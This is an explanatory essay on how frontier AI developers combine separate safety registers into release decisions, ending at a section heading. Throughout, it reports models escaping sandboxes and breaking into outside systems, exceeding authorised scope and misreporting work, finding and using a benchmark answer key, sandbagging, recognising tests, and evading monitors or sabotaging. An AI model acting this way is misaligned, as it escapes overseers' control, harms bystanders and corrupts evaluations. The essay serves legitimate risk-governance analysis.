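# Deciding whether a frontier AI model is ready for release when its safety findings sit in separate lists

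## What does it mean for a frontier model to be ready for release?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Most are large language models, which developers train on a vast body of text and then train further to act as assistants. These models can write code, answer questions about medicine or contract law and, when connected to the right tools, operate a computer for a user. A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Releasing a model means letting people outside the company use it, usually over the internet and without access to the file.

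Before a frontier model is released, someone at the company has to conclude that it is ready. There is usually plenty of evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests and its reasons for releasing the models, is more than 200 pages long. But the findings sit in separate lists, and established practice gives little help in combining them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most risk-management standards for AI were meant for narrow systems.

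### From training to general release

A model can do harm well before it is released. During reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt, it may run code and use tools. Developers therefore keep it in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training the company's frontier models with no live internet access. But this isolation can fail. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, on 20 September 2026 a model in training exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and gained limited access to the outside. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

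The next stage is internal deployment, in which the company's own staff use the model for practical work. At OpenAI, IT之家 reports, staff can give the model access to the wider internet, the workplace chat service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. A model can harm outsiders even when they cannot use it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a more capable unreleased model and versions of its GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails had escaped from a test environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared this to a new airplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were never passengers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that some kinds of misalignment (a model acting on aims its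 developer did not intend) are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through outside use.

A limited release gives access to selected users or withholds some functions. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to cybersecurity firms so that they could patch widely used software first. A general release opens a model to the public or to any paying customer. The two kinds of release need not happen in sequence. Anthropic announced Fable 5.1 for everyone and Mythos 5.1 for vetted users on the same day. Some models are never released, and Anthropic has no plans to release two of the models in its August risk report.

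A developer has to judge a model's readiness several times. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage, and its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards earlier for greater dangers. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while a model with "Critical" capability needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

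### A claim about a configuration

Calling a frontier model ready for release means that the developer accepts the risk posed by a specific version of the model, with specific safeguards, users and tools. If any of these change, the developer should review the evidence again.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model is given a set of known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine and has to turn one into a working attack. With the safeguards off, it succeeded in 245 of 250 trials. Members of the public don't get that capability from Fable 5.1, because a probe reads the model's internal activity and passes suspicious traffic to a classifier, a second model that can block it. On most interfaces, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers the flagged request. Fable 5.1 therefore performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, and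 Anthropic concluded that it gives attackers no more help than that model does.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relaxes some of these blocks and relies on checking who the user is, starting with life scientists and later including cybersecurity users. A third configuration of the same weights runs inside Claude Security, a product available to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers. It scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for human review, and its design limits what users can get out of the model.

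None of this makes the weights safe. The case for releasing Fable 5.1 is valid only as long as its safeguards work, and Anthropic says bypassing them is extremely difficult, "though not impossible".

Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, found the same structure at Meta, which judged that its Muse Spark model was probably high-risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards, but acceptable with them for use in the Meta AI assistant. Samadi argues that such a claim applies to a model deployed in a specific configuration and cannot be inferred from raw capability. The claim also requires stronger evidence about the safeguards, because it depends on them.

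It also matters which version of the model was tested. Anthropic's biology testers generally used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot of Mythos 5.1, which lacked the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. This is a sensible way to look for hidden capability, but the variant seemed to have somewhat worse scientific judgement than the model Anthropic meant to release. The company said this modestly lowered its confidence in the result.

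### Items, indicators and thresholds

A safety register is a maintained list of safety-relevant matters with its own owner, indicators and scale. Each entry, called an item, is a risk, a fault, a safeguard or an open incident. The other terms are easiest to understand through a single example, the biological risk of Mythos 5.1.

The item is the risk that the model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It has several indicators, which are the measurements or ratings that somebody uses to judge an item's state. Two long virology tasks test whether a model can plan the acquisition of a pathogen from start to finish. Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 on these as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Another test asks the model to design DNA fragments that would evade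 screening at gene-synthesis companies and still assemble into a virus. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten, well short of even the "low concern" mark. Anthropic doubts that the DNA design test is very informative about real viruses and intends to drop it.

A threshold is the value or described capability at which an item changes status and requires action. Here the threshold is the capability described in the item, which Anthropic labels CB-1. The 0.80 is only a sign that the model may be near it. Other thresholds are closer to plain numbers, such as AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's own AI progress.

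A safety margin is the distance a developer keeps from a threshold to allow for measurement error and later change. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether any model has passed CB-1, and treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had. It found that the model does not reach the next threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, but still added some extra restrictions on advanced biology. Safeguards can also include a margin. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic set its cyber classifiers to block some harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes a similar margin as temporary.

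Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic judges the residual CB-1 risk to be low but "still not negligible", given its classifiers, access controls, payments to people who report ways round them, and protection of the weights against theft. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, which an internal advisory group uses to assess the residual risk.

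The overall assessment comes last. It is a single conclusion about a model's risk or readiness, separate from the findings on each item. The summary of Anthropic's card gives conclusions for each area, such as a "low" risk of catastrophe from misalignment, but it doesn't rate the model as a whole. The closest thing to an overall rating is Anthropic's decision to release the model.

### What the registers hold

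By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on severe AI risks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine, protection of model weights in eleven and deployment safeguards in all twelve. A large developer's registers cover more than these elements. Outsiders see the registers mostly as chapters of a system card, with some details in company posts and press reports such as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

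| Register | An item | Its indicator | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Automation of AI research | Speed-up in the company's own AI progress due to AI; threshold 2× | Anthropic: no sustained 2× speed-up |
| Behaviour faults | Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks | Share of monitored outputs in internal use | Anthropic: below 0.01% |
| Safeguard robustness | Jailbreaks (ways round the safeguards) of Fable 5.1 in cybersecurity | Severity of the worst one found | Anthropic: no evidence of a critical one |
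| Security controls | Alerts on suspicious model activity | Time from concern to alert | Help Net Security: OpenAI's target is 30 minutes |
| Open incidents | Mythos 5.1 reading files outside its test environment | Severity rating | Anthropic: low |
| Outside evaluators' findings | Ability of Mythos 5.1 to automate research projects | METR's expert judgement | Likely unable to do so fully and reliably over several weeks |
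| Legal duties | A measurable risk tier that the model has not reached, for each systemic risk (EU Code of Practice) | Highest tier reached | Anthropic: tier 1 of 2 in cybersecurity |

OpenAI's 30-minute target comes with an instruction to staff that if they cannot establish within a further 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, they should pause the activity. The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A target like this describes the company's processes and applies to many models, whereas a virology score describes one model.

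An incident involving one model can affect the risk rating of later models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during testing. After disclosures like this, Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from very low to low, and the higher rating carried over to a later model, Mythos 5.1.

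METR's finding rests on 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic staff member, other information that METR could not disclose, and a few tests that METR ran over ten business days. Mythos 5.1 did very well on tasks with constant, objective feedback but fell below expert level on work that required judgement. METR said it had not set out to check whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds. An outside finding can therefore support a developer's conclusion without determining whether that conclusion is correct.

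Developers tend to cover legal requirements in a separate document. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice, but it kept its Preparedness Framework for the most serious risks. Anthropic's equivalent is its Frontier Compliance Framework, the source of the two cyber tiers in the table. Mythos 5.1 is in the lower tier and, according to Anthropic, getting closer to the upper one.

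### Two ways to be wrong

A developer can release a model that is unsafe in the chosen configuration, or hold back one that was safe.

The first error mostly harms people who had no say in the decision. In *Claude Mythos* (2026), the commentator thezvi argued that releasing Mythos Preview to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers unknown flaws in practically all important software. That release never happened, and thezvi admitted to taking Anthropic's word for the model's capability. The break-in at Hugging Face is firmer evidence of the harm such models can do to bystanders. A company can withdraw access to a model afterwards, but it cannot undo a data theft or an epidemic.

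Holding back also has drawbacks, and some of them reduce safety. OpenAI said that its tighter security requirements had caused significant expense and delay, and its expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The company gave safety and alignment research priority for its new secure environments, which means that the restrictions had affected that research too. Safeguards also block legitimate requests, and when a cyber classifier stops a programmer from fixing a vulnerability, attackers benefit. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), thezvi put the share of ordinary queries that set off the safeguards of Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, at roughly 5%, but pointed out that the practical alternative was no access to the stronger model at all.

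If the evidence and safeguards stay the same, a stricter standard reduces errors of the first kind but increases errors of the second. Better tools can reduce both. For example, Fable 5.1 blocks far less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, and its classifiers still score at the ceiling of Anthropic's test for catching harmful requests.

A bad release is also easier to notice than an unnecessary delay. It leaves victims and incident reports, whereas nobody can count the bugs that a withheld model would have fixed. A company that learns only from its visible mistakes will therefore underestimate the harm of delay.

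In September 2026, for example, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) that the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to the user. It did better than earlier models on "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult, and Jain described a trade-off between keeping to scope and avoiding laziness. Outsiders can't tell whether the delay prevented harm.

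The developer's response to such a mixed result depends on how it combines its findings. With a checklist, it would test each item against its own requirement, and the failure on scope would stand until somebody fixed it or formally excused it. With showstopper criteria, it would first check whether straying from scope is one of the few findings that block a release by themselves. With holistic judgement, it would weigh the straying against the gain in persistence, the safeguards around the model and its intended users, and reach one conclusion without a fixed formula.

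## Why do separate safety lists not add up to one answer?

Checklists, showstopper criteria and holistic judgement all start from comparable findings, which a frontier developer's registers don't supply. Ziosi and colleagues, who reviewed frontier AI risk management in April 2026, found that under their frameworks, developers tend to accept or reject risks one at a time, often with no explicit rule for combining them into one conclusion about the whole model. It is also unsettled whether a single unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable.

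Other industries have methods for combining different risks. The simplest is a weighted sum, and more elaborate methods account for how one risk affects another. Under a principle called "globally at least equivalent", a company may accept a new risk if it has removed at least as much risk elsewhere. A developer following this principle could accept a model that strays from its instructions more often because its biology classifiers had improved. But instruction-following and biology classifiers don't protect the same people from the same harm, and nobody has a common unit for comparing them. Ziosi and colleagues found little research on whether such methods carry over to frontier AI, where one model can contribute to financial losses, deaths, discrimination and a slow loss of public trust. They class the problem as a challenge to established risk management, which means companies can't solve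 it just by applying existing standards more carefully.

### Why the entries don't combine

The most visible obstacle is that the registers use different scales. Anthropic's findings on Mythos 5.1 alone include a share of outputs ("below 0.01%"), a severity rating ("low") and a tier number. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the EU Code of Practice lets a company rate one risk as "moderate" and give another as a range of probabilities multiplied by a range of damages in euros. Somebody could convert all of these to points out of 100, but the result would depend on the conversion. If "low" and "below 0.01%" both become 90, the two findings look equally good only because somebody chose those numbers. A score also hides how uncertain the original finding was.

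The findings also use different baselines. Some describe the total danger from a model, and others describe how much danger it adds to what already exists. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the baseline for help with biological weapons is the set of tools available in 2021, but the baseline for benefit to AI research is what the company's researchers could do in 2024. Anthropic judged the cyber risk of Fable 5.1 against an older Claude model. A model can be far more dangerous than anything available in 2021 and still be no more dangerous than its predecessor. If a developer compares each model only with the previous one, many small increases in danger can add up to a large one without any of the comparisons showing it.

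A baseline can also change while the model stays the same. The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the other developer.

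The findings may describe different versions of the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both test for dangerous capabilities on a version that almost never refuses, which ordinary customers may never use. A test of whether the model refuses harmful requests must use the version those customers will get. Incidents can involve yet another version. Some of the models that broke into Hugging Face had no guardrails, so the break-in is good evidence about what the weights can do but weaker evidence about how the product behaves with its safeguards on.

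The same break-in shows how one fault can appear several times under different names. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes it as a case of model misalignment. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose state is suing OpenAI, called it one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents, and the break-in could plausibly fall under both. It was also a failure of monitoring. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

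Duplicate entries can make a model look worse than it is, because the same problem is counted several times. They can also make it look better than it is. For example, once OpenAI had extended its monitoring, it could mark the monitoring entry as fixed, but that would not show whether the model had become less inclined to break out.

Some harms have no entry in the lists. OpenAI tracks a capability under the Preparedness Framework only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Harm that builds up slowly can easily fall outside these criteria. Ziosi and colleagues describe a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. Over months and many separate chats, ChatGPT had given him harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times. Developers run many of their behaviour tests on short conversations,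 which are poorly suited to finding a pattern like this. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many harms that don't meet the framework's criteria, so it may be watching for such cases elsewhere. But someone who reads only the framework's results will see no bad score for this kind of harm and may wrongly assume that the model was tested for it and did well.

### Tests that share a weakness

Several good results are more reassuring than one if the tests can fail independently. Suppose five tests each have a one-in-ten chance of missing a certain fault. All five will miss it once in 100,000 cases if their misses are independent, but once in ten if they always miss it for the same reason.

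One reason is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently because of it. This can distort a result in either direction. A model may behave well because it expects somebody to check, or badly because it concludes that nothing in the simulation is real. It may hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or appear more able than it is. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was probably answering questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found and used the answer key. Evaluation awareness can therefore affect capability registers as well as behaviour registers.

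Models have become good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on whether they could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the older models from the same company. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but it is several releases behind Fable 5.1, so current models may do better still.

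A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. Anthropic therefore looked for signs of test recognition in its models' internal activity. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, it found them in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, in 16% of a test for destructive coding, and in under 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to the study. During tests, models mention their suspicion less often, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment test. These figures come from different tests, but they suggest that a developer who counts only explicit mentions will underestimate how often a model recognises a test.

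Researchers agree less about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that suppressing a model's reasoning about being in a test made it act covertly more often, while adding such reasoning made it do so less often. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements that they are in a test have little effect on what they do. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A model could have one without the other, which may explain part of the disagreement. Because of this doubt, an outside evaluator has declined to give an alignment assessment of a model that seemed to recognise the test.

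Running more tests of the same kind doesn't remove the problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models, each scored from 0 to 1 for good behaviour. Model A scores 1 in tests and 0 in real use, while model B scores 0.5 in both. Over an equal mix of test-like and real situations, both average 0.5. The gap between the test score and the real-use score is 1 for model A and 0 for model B, but it can't be calculated from the average. Such a gap can also overturn a safety claim. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of tests and the developer's limit is 10%. If being in a test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%.

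OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mentions sandbagging only as one of five research topics. Sandbagging takes up a single row on a list, even though it affects how much anyone should trust the other rows.

### OpenAI's two frameworks side by side

OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks, but its Frontier Governance Framework divides those risks differently. The Preparedness Framework has three tracked categories, each with a High and a Critical level, and five research categories without levels. The Frontier Governance Framework has four risk categories, three of which have three tiers.

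| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | High, Critical | Tiers 2 and 3 | Close |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High, Critical | Tiers 2 and 3 | Close |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | In the same category as biological and chemical weapons, with no tiers of their own | Neither sets a specific threshold |
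| AI self-improvement | High, Critical | Part of loss of control | Partial |
| Autonomy and evading oversight | Research categories | Part of loss of control; tiers still exploratory | Partial |
| Manipulation | Left out | Own category, no tiers | None |
| Harm that counts as severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | Different |

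For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold and the Frontier Governance Framework's Tier 3 have almost identical wording. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra had met the Critical cyber threshold, so by that wording it would also belong in Tier 3. Yet the two frameworks define severe harm very differently. A cyberattack that cost $2 billion would count as severe harm under the Frontier Governance Framework but fall far short of the Preparedness Framework's definition.

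The biological tiers also use different baselines. A model belongs in Tier 1 if it offers minimal advantage over publicly available information, and in Tier 2 if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Public information has improved since 2021, so one model could fit both descriptions.

Loss of control is harder to match across the two lists. Tier 2 describes a model that can do an expert's work on long, complex tasks and reliably evade detection. High self-improvement describes a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, and evasion is not part of the definition. A capable model that monitors could easily catch might be High on one list but not clearly in Tier 2 on the other.

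The safeguards also differ by category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, points out that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. The framework also proposes a misalignment report for models with High capability in any tracked category, but only as a potential response to long-range autonomy. If OpenAI rated a model's cyber capability too low, it might also leave out protections against misalignment.

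This comparison may go out of date. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted the company's systems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes work on an additional framework, for training runs. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how models should behave, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models do not yet fully reflect the October version. A model that exceeds its authorised scope could plausibly have an entry under each of these documents.

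### Reconciling the registers

A developer can put its registers in order before deciding how to weigh them. The following six-step procedure doesn't require a common scale.

1. List every entry with its original wording, indicator and scale. Add the matters that no register covers, and mark them "no evidence".
2. Match entries that may describe the same thing. Compare the descriptions, since the titles often differ. It helps to ask whether one repair would resolve both entries.
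3. Merge the true duplicates and keep the worse finding, unless newer evidence from the release version justifies the better one. Keep the original entries on file. If two entries are only related, leave them separate.
4. Assign each item one owner, who answers for the whole problem and can't close it because another team has finished its part.
5. Date the evidence, and record the model version, safeguards and baseline behind it. In August OpenAI thought Astra might have reached the Critical cyber level, and by 1 September it had concluded that it had. An undated copy of the earlier finding would be misleading.
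6. Mark dependence between items that rely on the same kind of test, the same safeguard or the same assumption.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has converted its model's safety findings to scores from 0 to 100, where 100 is best. The lists contain 12 entries.

| Entry | Register | Original score | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine entries on other matters | Various | 95 each | 95 each |
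| "Cannot rule out the threshold" | Capability thresholds | 60 | 60 |
| Exceeding authorised scope | Behaviour faults | 40 | 40 |
| Exceeding authorised scope, "being fixed" | Open incidents | 85 | Merged with the entry above |

The two entries on scope describe the same fault. The behaviour team scored it 40 because the model still takes actions that users haven't authorised. The incident team scored it 85 because engineers are making good progress on a repair. But users would receive the model as it is now, so the merged item stays at 40 until a test of the repaired version supports a higher score. The developer assigns the item to the head of the behaviour team, who receives reports on the repair from the incident team.

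Eleven items remain: nine at 95, one at 60 and one at 40. The plain average rises slightly, from 86.7 to 86.8, even though there is no new evidence that the model is safer.

The 60 needs its written explanation beside it because it reflects a lack of knowledge. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. More testing might settle this item either way, but the fault on scope will remain until it is repaired.

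Suppose that five of the nine high scores come from behaviour tests that the model could recognise as tests. The developer leaves the scores at 95 but marks these five as dependent, because one discovery about how the model behaves outside tests could lower them all. Suppose also that the scope incident happened while staff were using the model for ordinary work. Evaluation awareness can't explain that incident, so the developer has firmer evidence for its worst score than for those five high scores.

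## How do developers' own rules turn many findings into one decision?

Under most developers' published rules, a test score above a preset level triggers a review, and a small group of people then weighs the evidence and accepts or rejects the remaining risk. The rules are fairly precise about what triggers a review and who signs the result. They give much less guidance on how to weigh a finding on biology against one on unauthorised actions, so the group has to use its own judgement.

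### OpenAI's path from test score to release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to release. It also applies to agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that only staff will use, if they are a substantial advance in capability. Existing models are covered again if their conditions of use change a lot, such as when customers can now train them further. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, decides whether the framework applies.

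Each of these models first goes through automated tests called scalable evaluations. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for these tests in advance, a score at which the model may have reached High or Critical capability. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to read them. The advisory group can then conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or a laboratory study.

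The score alone does not decide the outcome, because the framework also calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". As written, the framework leans towards caution in this judgement. It mentions a finding of "not crossed" only for models that stayed below the indicative thresholds, so a high score should lead to safeguards or more research. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools and prompts may reveal more capability.

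If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways severe harm could occur in the planned deployment, match each to specific safeguards, and choose a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard. The report also estimates the residual risk. The advisory group considers it alongside the model's capability and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stricter conditions.

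OpenAI's chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. The company's leaders appoint the advisory group's members and chair, and can decide without the group. A board committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. OpenAI must keep a record of the group's decision and reasoning. For major releases, it also publishes the scope of its testing, the results for each tracked category and its reasons for deploying the model.

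This process never requires anyone to combine the categories. The framework's first version did, by using a model's highest category rating as its overall rating. OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o gives the model an overall risk of medium because it was borderline medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories. The rule was crude, since a model with one medium rating got the same overall rating as a model with four, but anyone could check it. Version 2, from April 2025, has no overall rating. It drops the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said had no practical role in its work, and moves persuasion out of the framework.

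Version 2 does use a compensatory rule, one that lets good results offset bad ones, for safeguards against misaligned models. OpenAI can argue that a model can't act alone, has good values, follows instructions, couldn't escape oversight, or can't do damage from its environment. For each plausible route to severe harm, one sound argument can be enough. A model that strays from its instructions could therefore pass because its monitoring is good. This works only if the model can't also defeat the monitoring. The framework partly covers this by requiring the safeguards to withstand any ability to undermine them that testers discover.

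### What changed after the Hugging Face break-in

For most models, the process above starts when somebody wants to release them. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened earlier, during testing. The framework allows for checks during development if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could already pose a severe risk. But these checks are less reliable when the forecasts are wrong, and OpenAI had underestimated the model that escaped.

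OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stronger safeguards throughout training: the break-in and preliminary evidence that Astra might have Critical cyber capability. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while using smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour.

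Help Net Security reported that OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet, then assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. OpenAI introduced some of the new controls on suspicion alone. After concluding on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, more than three weeks before it confirmed the finding.

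By November OpenAI had built these measures into the safety reviews it requires between stages. During research, the main concern is containment. Before and during internal deployment, the company tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely, and for external deployment it adds protection against large-scale misuse. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can also halt a research workload's model output within 35 seconds, using a central system that doesn't depend on each project having its own off switch.

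In September, OpenAI published early guidelines for the safety documentation it thinks developers should require before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. They cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. The long-term aim is a full safety case. OpenAI has also begun letting four outside organisations assess its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

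The status of OpenAI's planned rewrite of the Preparedness Framework is less clear. Much of the framework dates back to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds to classify Astra, and it does not seem to have published a new version by mid-November. In version 2, OpenAI had said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level, and that it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Instead, it described the safeguards in the same post that announced Astra's Critical rating. The safeguards may well be good, but OpenAI was writing the rules for this level when it already had a model there.

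*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains. An outsider can't use the framework to check either account because it names the people who review and decide but describes those who develop the evaluations only as "our team".

### Anthropic's verdicts and its cost-benefit test

Anthropic puts more of its company-wide reasoning into one document, a Risk Report that it publishes every three to six months under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic describes the policy as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The first report, from February 2026, covers the capabilities and safeguards of all the company's models, including those that only staff use.

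For each threat, Anthropic judges both the marginal and the absolute risk. The marginal risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. The absolute risk is what the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. A company's marginal risk can be low even when the absolute risk is high.

In its February ratings, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk of its models helping with known chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk from novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty, and the risk from automated research "very low".

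The sabotage rating combines many findings in one such phrase. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was unlikely to have dangerous goals, given its training and earlier models' behaviour. It also argued that an alignment assessment had found no such goals, that the model couldn't have deceived the assessors consistently, and that the model could do little complex reasoning without writing it down. On one set of maths problems, when the model had to answer without written reasoning, it solved half of those that take a person about 3.3 minutes. Anthropic then considered eight ways sabotage might happen, such as hiding a flaw in code or corrupting a later model's training data, and the safeguards against each.

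These arguments partly depend on one another. For instance, Anthropic used older Claude models to run or score parts of the alignment assessment. It trusts them mainly because people spent dozens of hours reviewing their output, and to a lesser extent because they have a good record in real use. A fault shared by the Claude models could weaken both the assessment and the evidence from real use.

The final step is to weigh risks against benefits. Anthropic noted that the risk from each threat was low and concluded that continuing to develop and deploy its models was justified. The benefits it counted were that, as a frontier company, it can support useful applications, make safety practices easier for others to adopt, and inform governments about AI. It cautioned, however, that the effects of AI speeding up AI development were difficult to analyse.

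Anthropic reached a combined decision here but did not give a rule for combining findings. With four low ratings, it did not have to decide a hard case, and it acknowledged that the benefits would matter more to the argument if the risks rose. The benefits are also hard to test. Almost any successful release helps a company stay at the frontier, so that benefit could count in favour of releasing a risky model as well as a safe one.

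The threats can't simply be added up either. Anthropic gives priority to forms of sabotage that would make another catastrophe much more likely, for example by half, which would raise a 2% chance to 3%. Listing sabotage with its own separate probability of causing harm would miss this connection.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report if the company relies partly on a marginal-risk argument to proceed. The trust is separate from the company's shareholders and helps choose the board. An independent reviewer must examine the report if a model meets a very high capability standard and Anthropic has removed significant parts of the report from the public version. Anthropic says that since version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, the trust can also request an outside review and must approve the company's choice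 of reviewers.

Models come out more often than Risk Reports, so many release decisions depend on the latest report plus a new system card. The card describes what is different about the new model, and older conclusions can carry over, as the raised misalignment rating did for Mythos 5.1. Readers therefore need both documents to see the whole argument for a release.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, which describe abilities that could lead to severe harm without extra protection. The company runs early-warning tests with alert thresholds meant to go off before a model reaches a level. If a model has reached one or more levels, an internal governance body must find the safety case adequate for each of them before general release, so a strong case on cybersecurity can't make up for a weak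 one on biology.

xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 is closer to a plain numerical test. To deploy a system, xAI aimed for it to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. Outsiders can understand limits like these and could try to check them. But a model that lies 49% of the time on MASK would pass, and a model that recognises the benchmark might score much better than it behaves elsewhere. A precise limit is helpful only if the number is strict enough and the test measures the right thing.

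### What the EU Code asks for

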